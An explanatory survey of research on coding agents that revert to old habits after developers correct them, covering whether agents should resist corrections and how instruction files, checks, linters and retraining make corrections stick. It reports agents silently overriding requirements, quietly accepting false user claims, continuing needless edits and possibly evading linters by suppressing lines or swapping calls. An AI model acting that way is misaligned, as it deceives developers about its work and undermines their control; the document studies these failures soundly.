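A researcher can blame a violation on habit only after establishing that the agent had read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents obey open-source projects' policies on AI-written contributions. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never opened the policy file, so it hadn't seen the rule and wasn't overriding it.

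*Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on simulated office work, had the opposite result. A program searched the logs for the text of the rule and found it in 99.1% of 1,016 violations. In a smaller sample, the agent had usually written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Its most common justification was the user's goal, which is a separate cause from habit or a weak correction. So even when we know from the log that the agent read the rule, the violation could have several explanations.

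A useful log would save the exact text the model received before each action, including instruction files and summaries. Summaries matter because an outsider can't reconstruct the conversation they replaced. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) treats this replacement, called compaction, as a point beyond which its method can't identify causes. The log should also record the model's name, which is missing from most of Tang and colleagues' data, and the state of the project's files. With complete file edits, a program could search for every return of a banned call, including those the developer missed.

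Such a log would still show only what happened, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. It proposes restoring the agent to the moment before the failure, changing one thing in its history and running it again. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for a single decision. The system leaves the earlier steps alone, edits only the text the model sees, and samples the next action several times with each version of the text.

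Applied to reversion, this method could separate a strong habit from a weak correction. Researchers could start with real cases, like the 142 pairs of corrections and violations behind *TellOnce*, and run each one 100 times with the correction and 100 times without it. These are two invented results:

| Old call without the correction | Old call with the correction | Correction divides the odds by |
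|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 20 of 100 | about 200 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | about 1.7 |

Both models revert in a fifth of the runs, and their logs could look identical, even though the first has a very strong habit that the correction mostly overcame and the second has a mild habit that the correction barely affected. Researchers could find out how much the surrounding code contributed by replacing the old calls elsewhere in the project and running the test again. To find out whether post-training created the habit, they would also have to repeat the test on a copy of the model saved before that stage. For most commercial agents, only the company that trained the model has such a copy.

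## Should a model always follow the correction?

Some resistance to correction is useful because developers sometimes misremember a library, misdiagnose a bug or leave an outdated rule in an instruction file. A model that accepted every such mistake would write broken code. Counting reversions as failures assumes that the developer was right.

### The case for resistance

A model's prior summarises a lot of evidence. Its training data includes an enormous number of programs that call Python's built-in function `sorted`, while a message saying that Python has removed it is one person's report. Suppose developers are 1,000 times as likely to report a removal that happened as one that didn't. If a library function had a 1 in 20 chance of being removed since the model's training, such a report raises the probability that it was removed to 98%. For a built-in like `sorted`, where the chance might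 be 1 in 10,000, the same report raises it to only about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model should accept the report about the library function and check the one about `sorted`.

This argument doesn't cover most reversions. In those cases, the model's prior reflects how often code uses a function, which is weak evidence of whether the maintainers have since deprecated it. For example, Python's maintainers deprecated `utcnow()` in 2023, so code written in 2020 can't reflect that decision.

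Models can also follow users too readily. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs with a correct diagnosis, a confident but wrong one, or none. In one program, a misspelled method name caused a crash, and the wrong diagnosis blamed a different method. A model changed that method and left the misspelling. The three open models fixed fewer programs with a wrong diagnosis than with none. When asked separately to judge the wrong diagnoses, all five models recognised most of them as wrong. They may not have evaluated the diagnosis while writing the fix, since they weren't asked to.

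Written rules can be wrong too. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Claude Code usually followed outdated instruction files, although it pointed out their conflict with the code in 79 of 80 runs. Codex CLI pointed out the conflict in only two of 80. In 17 of the 20 runs where Codex CLI rewrote working code, the project's original tests then failed.

### When the user's own code is wrong

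Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, tested what happens when a user changes the code during a task and gets it wrong. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, adds these changes to existing tasks, mainly 200 bug fixes from real Python projects:

1. Three models attempt each task, and a program finds the lines that their attempts have in common.
2. A separate agent, which can see the correct fix, writes a small, plausible but wrong edit near those lines. The edits average seven changed lines.
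3. The researchers run the tests to confirm that the edit doesn't solve the task. For 150 of the 192 edits, the tests still failed after they added the correct fix. For the other 42, the correct fix no longer applied cleanly. Eight tasks had no usable edit, so the agent received only messages.
4. When the agent being tested reads or changes the relevant code, the system inserts the edit, along with a message from a simulated user who believes it is correct. This happens up to three times. The messages become firmer, and the last one tells the agent to stop reverting the edit.

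Across nine models, the edits lowered the average share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points. The losses ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with edits | Failed runs in which the agent changed or removed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 53% |
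| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 16% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18% |

Each model tried each task three times with the edits and three times without. A task counted as solved if most of the three runs succeeded. Of the 1,356 cases solved without the edits, 215 (15.9%) were unsolved with them. Another 71 cases were solved only with the edits. Chance alone would move about as many cases in each direction, so perhaps a third of the 215 would have changed anyway.

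The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed runs on tasks the model had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something that was also wrong.

Across the nine models, those that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This doesn't show that challenging the edit caused the better results, because the sample is small and stronger models may be better both at spotting a bad edit and at finishing the task. The challenge rate also comes only from failed runs, as in the last column of the table.

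The wrong edits lowered the average for seven models by 7.2 points. When Tan and colleagues inserted small helpful edits instead, the average for the same models changed by only 0.1 points, so interruption wasn't the main problem. Persuasion wasn't the main problem either, since messages without a code change moved the results by between −2.0 and +3.0 points in a test of four models.

A model could ignore the user's message and still fail the task. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the messages as a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider has planted in text the model reads. It wrote the correct fix but left three copies of the user's code in place, and the task failed.

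SWE-Touch scores agents only on the final tests. An agent that quietly deleted the user's work and passed the tests would succeed, while one that kept the edit as the user insisted, and explained that it would break the fix, would fail. The benchmark shows that resisting the user helps an agent finish a task when the user is wrong, but not how the agent should treat the user.

### Memory or context

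The right balance also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each of six models had stored in memory, then used the same conflicts between memory and text in five kinds of task: copying from a passage, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory alone, combining memory with a passage, and comparing two passages that disagreed.

The false passages came in plausible and implausible versions. If a model believed that asteroid debris had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might say that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one might say that a dance party did. When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 with a passage that matched its memory, 33.7 with a plausible false one and 71.8 with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible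 passage than with one that matched its memory. The model relied too much on the passage in the first task and too much on memory in the second, so making a model rely more on its context would fix the second problem and worsen the first. Repeating the passage, for example, helped on tasks that depended on the passage but could hurt on tasks that depended on memory.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, uses a similar idea to explain why Longpre and colleagues found models stubborn while Xie and colleagues found them receptive. The proposal separates three situations, or regimes:

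- The model sees a single document, and its answer depends mainly on how coherent that document is.
- The model's own answer is also in play, and what matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
- The task says which source to use, and that instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested the proposal on five models by giving them false one-sentence answers to questions such as who directed a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer:

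| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer almost every time. Changing that instruction shifted the adoption rates by 29 to 94 percentage points, more than anything else in the study. The tests didn't vary how coherent the documents were, so the evidence for the first regime comes from the earlier studies.

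How well a model could recall the fact also mattered. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of obscure subjects and 71.0% of well-known ones. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts.) Switching was partly sensible, because the models often had no correct answer to keep. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly.

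### Facts and preferences

Whether a model should resist a correction depends first on whether the correction is a factual claim or an instruction. A model may have reason to resist a claim like "Python removed `sorted`", because it can be false. "Use async/await in this project" is an instruction, and the developer has the authority to decide this for the project, however much public code uses `.then()` chains.

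Under Anthropic's guidance, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cites human autonomy as a reason for models to follow developers' and users' instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. Neither company extends this to instructions that would cause serious harm.

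Code that looks like a mistake to an agent is often deliberate. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined discussions in which developers rejected agents' code-review comments. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the design was intentional, and in 67 the agent's suggestion was incorrect.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* distinguishes rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can check against the code. Some corrections contain both. For example, a developer may ban a library because they wrongly believe that nobody maintains it. The agent can point out the mistake, but it should follow the ban until the developer lifts it.

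### Three corrections

Suppose a developer writes, "Python has removed `sorted`, so use `new_sorted`", much like the artificial deprecations in Bae and colleagues' tests. An agent that followed this would write code that crashes, unless the project defines `new_sorted`. The agent can check in seconds by searching the project for that name and running `sorted([2, 1])` in the project's version of Python. If the claim is false, it should report that `sorted` still works and `new_sorted` doesn't exist, and ask whether to keep `sorted`. If the developer still wants to avoid `sorted`, the agent can treat that as a preference and use a list's `.sort()` method.

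The second correction, "Next.js now uses `proxy.ts` instead of `middleware.ts`," is true but newer than the model's training data. Following it means creating `proxy.ts`, even though the model learned only the old name. The agent should check which version of Next.js the project has installed and what the documentation for that version says. Reading the documentation is worthwhile even if the agent already accepts the correction, because documentation improved results more than anything else tested in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. The agent should object if the project still runs version 15, where the change doesn't apply, but not just because `proxy.ts` is missing from the model's training data.

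The third is a house style rule: "Use `print()` for progress messages, not `logging`." Following it means using `print()` in the twentieth file as well as the first. No fact settles which is better, but the agent can check what the rule covers and whether it is current. If every existing module uses `logging`, the rule may be out of date, and the agent should mention that. It can also object once, perhaps because `logging` makes it easier to turn messages off, and then write `print()`.

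Checking helps only if the result changes what the agent does. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of long coding conversations, found that well-aimed questions could expose a false premise in a request, but that a model sometimes followed a wrong instruction even after establishing the correct facts about the project.

### Why an objection should be open

An agent with a good reason to doubt a correction usually has that reason when it first reads the correction. If an agent is told to stop using `utcnow()`, complies for nineteen files, and then uses it in the twentieth with no new evidence or explanation, it isn't exercising judgment, and the arguments for resisting corrections don't excuse it.

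An open objection also lets the developer settle the question. They may know about a deployment constraint the agent can't see, or they may realise they were wrong. If the agent silently reverts, the developer first has to find the old call, which may still run and pass the tests, and then work out whether the agent missed, misunderstood or overrode the instruction. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines part of a task, and not to pass off deliberately worse work as its best.

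*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can override a requirement without saying it disagrees. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data into typed objects. It considered an implementation that met the requirement, but it preferred to keep an existing error, so it reinterpreted the requirement to allow it. The result failed two of 69 tests. The developer could have answered in one line if the agent had asked about the error.

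Silently going along with a false claim also hides the problem. In a test from *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Codex CLI went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code did so in none of its six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own tool and in all six in another, so the software around the model may also matter. Six replies are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that products differ widely.

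Agents also need to say when a request has stopped being useful. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer repeatedly ask Codex and Claude Code to refactor code that was already clean. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, and sometimes resumed editing after declaring the work complete. A developer is entitled to ask for more refactoring, but the agent should first say that another round probably won't improve anything.

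An agent that objects too often would be tiresome, and Anthropic warns against asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. During an unattended run, nobody may be available to answer them. When a choice is easy to undo, such as whether to use `print()` or `logging`, the agent can follow the rule and note its doubt in the final report, as Claude Code usually did with the outdated files. It should stop and ask before making a change that is hard to reverse, such as deleting data.

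## What keeps a corrected habit from coming back?

Even an agent that voices its objections openly will sometimes go back to `utcnow()`, because most reversions aren't disagreements. A developer can put the correction where the agent reads it in every session, have a program check the agent's work, or use a model with modified weights. A better reminder should be enough if corrections are too weak, but if the habit is too strong in the weights, or training made it a preference, the developer may need to catch the mistake afterwards or find a model with different training.

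### Instruction files and rules of precedence

The usual reminder is an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md. Anthropic advises developers to add to it when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when they retype a correction from the last session. Claude Code can also write similar notes itself, based on the developer's corrections. Either way, the correction outlasts the chat.

Anthropic describes both kinds of note as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model's prior can still outweigh a line in CLAUDE.md, as it can any other correction. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. Claude Code also joins all the instruction files it finds instead of letting one override another, so it doesn't resolve conflicts between them.

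A developer might try to settle such conflicts with a rule that one document always takes precedence. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested this with 52 scenarios, each containing a stored memory of the user's preferences and a skill file that contradicted it. In one scenario, the memory recorded that the user deploys to `api.legacy.com`, the skill file allowed deployment only to `api.v2.com`, and the task was just to start the deployment. A program checked which source the agent had followed.

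Pandey ran each scenario three times on three open models, with and without a sentence in the system prompt that gave skill files "absolute and total precedence". The table shows how often the models followed the skill, first without that sentence and then with it:

| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
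| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

The sentence worked fairly well on the two stronger models, though Llama 3.3 70B still failed to comply in 17% of format conflicts and 13% of factual ones. The paper's abstract understates the remaining non-compliance as 3–10%. On the smallest model, the sentence failed for facts and procedures, where the apparent drops could be chance because each figure comes from only 13 scenarios.

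A developer who writes "this file overrides everything else" to get rid of an old function could also remove a limit that someone set on purpose. In Pandey's permission scenarios, the user's memory contained a rule against something that the skill's instructions required, such as migrating a database without the user's approval. GPT-OSS-20B usually refused to do it until Pandey added the sentence about precedence, even though that sentence didn't mention permissions or safety. Across all the scenarios, the model stopped to ask the user in 31 runs before the change and 11 after it. A narrower rule, such as "for dates and times, this file overrides the existing code", should be less risky, although Pandey didn't test one.

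The order of the two texts also mattered. All three models followed the skill more often on facts and procedures when it came right before the task, but the two Llama models followed it less often on format. Moving a correction closer to the task may therefore help, but not reliably.

Both conflicting sources were in the context, so the experiment shows how well models obey a statement about which source takes priority, but not how well such a statement overcomes a habit in the weights.

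### Rules as text and rules as checks

*TellOnce* compares reminders with checks, using one person's real corrections. The researchers went through 32 long transcripts from about two months of work with coding agents. They built new tasks from 19 cases in which an agent had violated a correction, and left the person's preference out of each task's wording. They then scored six models' attempts on 29 preferences about workflow, style and file cleanup.

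| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, compiled into checks | 70.1% |

The models still violated 45% of the preferences with every rule in their context. Showing them only the relevant rules didn't help, so distraction by the other rules probably wasn't the main problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, while others treated the rules as less important than finishing the task.

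The 45% probably overstates how often models ignore an ordinary rule, because the researchers kept only preferences that had caused trouble repeatedly. They also chose to study a single user, so the rates depend on that person's preferences. The gain from 54.0% to 70.1% combines the effects of two changes, which this test can't separate. The compiled rules stated when they applied and what counted as a violation, and a checker then compared the agent's behaviour with those criteria.

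### From a correction to a check

The researchers' system, also called TellOnce, creates such checks from ordinary conversation. One example starts with a developer writing, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

1. A language model reads the message and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction.
2. The model uses the recent conversation to work out what the developer wants and where it applies. The words "in this project" limit the rule to one project. If the developer had written "for this refactor only", the system wouldn't have stored a rule.
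3. The system compares the new rule with the ones it already has, and revises or replaces an old rule where necessary.
4. It then writes a check. A simple rule, such as a word limit, can become ordinary code. This one needs judgement, so the system writes instructions for a model that acts as the checker. The checker will need the edited file and the earlier text, and must decide whether the reason for the workaround is still understandable.
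5. The system tests the check on three to nine invented examples. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers, and the check becomes active only if every label and every result agrees.
6. In a later task, the agent edits a file containing the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." It keeps the retry but deletes the explanation. The checker reports what is missing, and the system asks the agent to revise the file.

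If the agent then writes "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once", the check passes, because the rule allows rewording. If the checker doesn't have access to the earlier comment, it returns "unknown" and doesn't block anything. The system makes at most three revision requests per user message, and the agent can appeal against a judgement once before each reply.

TellOnce often can't create a check for a rule. In a test with 31 rules, 19 were impossible to judge reliably from what the system could observe. Of the other 12, eight got a check that passed all its examples. TellOnce can still show the agent a rule that has no check, but only as a reminder.

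The system also has to find the relevant rules. It found 93.3% of them when it had 47 rules to choose from, but 80.0% when it had 497. A developer who saves every small correction may therefore make the system more likely to miss the important ones.

When the checker does run, it is fairly accurate. In a test on 48 pieces of work, it missed one of the 24 violations and wrongly flagged two of the 24 acceptable pieces. If a corrected agent still writes `utcnow()` once in 21 calls, as in the earlier example, and fixes everything the checker catches, the chance that at least one old call remains in a 40-call project would fall from 86% to about 8%. The checker would also wrongly flag about three correct calls.

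### New tasks without new corrections

The researchers also tested whether corrections carried over to other tasks. Simulated users with fixed preferences corrected the agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze what the system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, in which agents work with files that change over time, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena.

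This table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference:

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Learned rules as text | Full system with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
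| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

The full system also had fewer violations than PGMem, the best of the competing memory systems, in all six comparisons. Its task scores were within about 1.6 points of the best alternative's.

In most of these comparisons, well-written rules helped more than the checks did. On travel planning, checks added at most 2.7 points over the same rules given as plain text, but on ClawArena the checks added 15 to 16 points.

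Some of that gain may be an artefact, because GPT-6 Luna both checked the agents' work and scored the final answers. If an agent revises an answer until GPT-6 Luna accepts it, GPT-6 Luna is more likely to accept it again when scoring, even though the scorer couldn't see the results of the checks. A different model or human graders would have made the test fairer.

Neither benchmark is mainly about writing code. The researchers tested coding separately, on 49 tasks from a benchmark called SWE-Together, after the system had learned from feedback on 60 others. The average score for the quality of the final work rose from 57.6 to 58.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 62.8 to 68.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't measure whether the agents returned to old habits.

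### Linters and tests

A developer who wants to keep `utcnow()` out of a project doesn't need a learning system. A *linter*, a program that inspects code without running it, can find the call by name. With Ruff, a popular linter for Python, these lines in the project's settings file are enough:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"datetime.datetime.utcnow".msg = "Use datetime.now(timezone.utc) instead."
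```

If the agent runs the linter after each edit, it sees this message, with the file and line number, soon after writing the old call. The check is therefore also a specific, timely correction. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, showing models the error from a failed test helped them more than documentation did, which suggests that this kind of feedback works well.

Tests can also catch the call if the developer runs them with Python's `-W error::DeprecationWarning` option, which turns deprecation warnings into errors. A test that runs the old line in the logging module would then fail. Tests would also fail if another library the project uses triggers a deprecation warning, so the developer may have to list exceptions.

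An agent can satisfy a check without following the correction. It might make the linter ignore the line, or switch to `utcfromtimestamp()`, which the settings above don't ban. Developers can make this harder by also running the check on a server whose settings the agent can't edit. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends a "PreToolUse hook", a check that runs before an action and can block it without relying on Claude to follow instructions.

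Programs can detect some habits much more easily than others:

| Habit | What a program can detect | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated APIs | The old name, an old parameter, a deprecation warning | Whether the new call does what the old one did |
| Libraries and tools | Imports, new dependencies, commands the agent runs | Whether a task justifies an exception |
| Default style | Formatting, naming, missing or banned syntax | Whether a comment or error check is useful |
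| Mocks | Imports and calls from a mocking library | Whether a handwritten stand-in is acceptable |

A ban on deprecated functions is the easiest rule to enforce automatically because the old pattern usually has a fixed name. Formatting rules are nearly as easy, since a formatter can rewrite the file no matter how the agent wrote it. A rule against unnecessary error handling is much harder to enforce, because a program can count error checks but can't easily tell which ones the code needs.

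A linter can only partly enforce a rule against mocks. It can ban `unittest.mock`, but an agent could write its own `FakeDatabase` class and hide the same failures. The rule may also have exceptions, like the one for the language model in browser-use. Developers can avoid much of this by checking what the code does instead of how it is written. If the server also runs a few tests against a real database, a mock elsewhere can't hide a broken query from those tests.

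### Training on documentation or on examples

Checks don't change the model's habits. In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) asked whether researchers could instead update what a model knows about a function. They had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to functions in seven Python packages, such as a `reverse` option for NumPy's `argsort`, and write 670 programming problems that require the changed functions. They used invented changes because real ones would soon end up in new models' training data.

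A solution counted only if it passed the tests with the new version of the function and failed at least one with the old version. That showed that the program actually depended on the change. These are the success rates of three open models at the first attempt:

| Model | No help | Documentation in the prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
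| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

Training on the documentation barely helped. Training on solved problems that used the new function helped much more, and it also beat putting the documentation in the prompt. But the researchers didn't try putting the solved problems in the prompt, so part of the advantage may come from having examples rather than from training on them. The stronger commercial models of the time did well without any of this training. Claude 3.5 went from 2.9% to 58.7% when given the documentation in the prompt.

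Training on examples also weakened two of the three models. On HumanEval, a set of short, unrelated Python problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 39.8% to 17.0% and DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's from 67.1% to 37.3%, while DeepSeek-Coder v1's rose slightly. The two drops were large given that each model had learned a change to only one function at a time.

### Training a model to use the correction

In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to make better use of documentation in the prompt, instead of trying to store each new function in the weights. They built about 2,000 training exercises from real updates to data-science libraries. In each exercise, the model gets some old code and a note about the update, and must rewrite the code to use the new API.

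The model earns a reward for each answer. Code that Python can't parse gets −2. For valid code, the reward is

3.5 × (similarity to the correct answer) − 1.5

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. A nearly correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 earns 1.65. (A further reward of +1 or −1 depends on whether the answer follows the required format.) Partial credit turned out to matter. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the model improved by 1.1 points on CodeUpdateArena, compared with 7.4 points when they rewarded similarity.

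Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 67.3% to 78.7% with a variant of the training algorithm, beating the 75.7% scored by the 32-billion-parameter version without this training. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 rose from 59.1% to 63.6%. The prompt always contained the documentation for the changed function.

Wu and colleagues appear to have counted any working solution, even one that avoids the changed function, which is why their scores are so much higher than those in the table above. Some of the gain could therefore have come from better general coding ability, but that seems unlikely because both models' scores on a harder version of HumanEval fell by 2.4 points.

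Ordinary training on the same exercises, in which the model imitates the correct answers, did worse. It raised Qwen's score by 2.1 points but cut its HumanEval score from 84.1 to 70.2. (The paper reports this drop as 11.7 points, but the two scores differ by 13.9.) DeepSeek-Coder got worse on both benchmarks.

The researchers describe the untrained model as "lazy" about updates in the prompt. In one example, it ignored a change to `math.sin` that the prompt described, while the trained model used the change correctly. Most of the errors that remained after training were unrelated to API updates. On 20 problems that involved several changes at once, the trained model solved 60%, up from 35% before training.

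### Removing the old call

Other researchers try to remove the old pattern from the weights. *Unlearning* means training a model to make certain outputs less likely, while *knowledge editing* means training it to give a particular new answer. According to *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), older editing methods such as MEMIT are unusable for code because they store single facts, like a country's capital.

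Liu and colleagues, whose *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* supplied the `torch.norm` example, compared eight unlearning methods on three small models. They collected cases in which the model had actually written the deprecated function in at least one of five attempts. The best overall method, Gradient Difference, adjusts the weights to minimise

penalty on code to keep − penalty on code to forget

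Initial training uses the same penalty. Lowering the first term makes the model more likely to write the acceptable code, and raising the second makes it less likely to write the deprecated call.

The researchers also tested AdaLoRA-L, an editing method from *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) that trains the model to write the replacement and changes only the layers most closely tied to the function. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B:

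| Method | Wrote the deprecated call | Wrote the replacement | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Gradient Difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 13.1% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Random Label Fine-tuning | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8% | 88.0% | 4.3% |

Random labels reduced deprecated calls the most, but the model could hardly write code afterwards. AdaLoRA-L was very good at getting models to produce the replacement, but it was nearly as destructive. It reduced HumanEval scores by an average of about 90% across the three models, even though it changed only a few layers.

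Research on editing facts has found similar problems. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any change to the weights affects other knowledge stored there. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), repeated edits can make a model forget earlier ones and, in severe cases, ruin its general ability.

Even Gradient Difference sometimes changed which function the models used on prompts that had nothing to do with the forgotten functions. On those prompts, the three models kept using the same function as before in 76% to 95% of cases. But the method also worked on unseen code, where Qwen's rate of deprecated calls fell from 33.9% to 5.1%.

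Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, combine removal with replacement. Their method, CURE, takes an existing unlearning method and adds a term that rewards the model for giving the new code a higher probability than the old:

−log σ(average log-probability of the new code − average log-probability of the old code)

Here σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the old code is more likely, the term is large, and training pushes the probability of the corrected code up and that of the old code down.

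On one 3-billion-parameter model, an existing method reduced deprecated calls from 57.4% to 11.7%, but the model mostly switched to functions other than the intended replacement. With the version of CURE that includes the added term, deprecated calls fell to 4.2% and the replacement appeared in 51.6% of completions. That version also lowered the HumanEval scores of the four models tested by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

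These figures come from code that the researchers had used for training. They also tested unseen code, but only in up-to-date surroundings, where the models had rarely used deprecated functions to begin with. They did not test unseen code in outdated surroundings, where a model seems most likely to revert.

### One set of weights for many users

A vendor can reasonably train every user's model away from `utcnow()`, because Python's maintainers deprecated it for everyone. Most other corrections depend on the project. The browser-use project bans mocks in most tests, while Home Assistant tells agents to mock external services. If a vendor trained its model to avoid mocks, the new default would suit browser-use better and Home Assistant worse. The model can tell which project it is working on only from its context.

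Preferences also change faster than vendors release models, and many have exceptions or apply to just one project. A developer can delete a line from CLAUDE.md in seconds, but a vendor would have to retrain the model.

A company could train its own copy of an open model, or a small add-on to the weights for each team. CodeUpdateArena and ReCode both used such add-ons. But training would need far more data than one developer is likely to produce. Liu and colleagues used about 3,000 examples to make one small model forget 81 functions, whereas the user in *TellOnce* left 142 usable corrections in two months. The company would also have to test whether training had made each copy worse at unrelated code.

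A vendor can give every user a model trained to follow whatever correction the context contains, just as ReCode trains models to follow documentation. The developer would still have to write the correction down.

### Which explanation the results favour

The results for reminders partly support the second view. Putting rules in the context cut violations in the *TellOnce* diagnostic from 68.4% to 45%, and fuller documentation helped greatly in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. But many clear rules still failed, so making corrections clearer is unlikely to be enough. Pandey's sentence also worked on some models but not others, so a correction's strength depends partly on the model.

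Checks are harder to interpret because a linter catches `utcnow()` whatever caused the model to write it. The gains in *TellOnce* suggest that agents could often follow a rule they had just broken, so inability wasn't the whole problem. That fits the second view, since a failed check is a specific correction that arrives at the right moment, but it also fits the third.

Unlearning can weaken a habit by changing the weights, without any correction in the context. This fits the first view, but unlearning would also work on a preference that came from post-training. Stronger evidence for the first view is that functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove. The first view predicts a stronger habit in these cases because the model had seen many uses of the old call and little or no code written after the change.

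ReCode gives the best support for the third view. Two copies of a model with the same initial training read the same documentation, and the one with extra reward training made better use of it. This shows that training can change how much a model relies on what it reads, but not that training had created a preference for the old functions.
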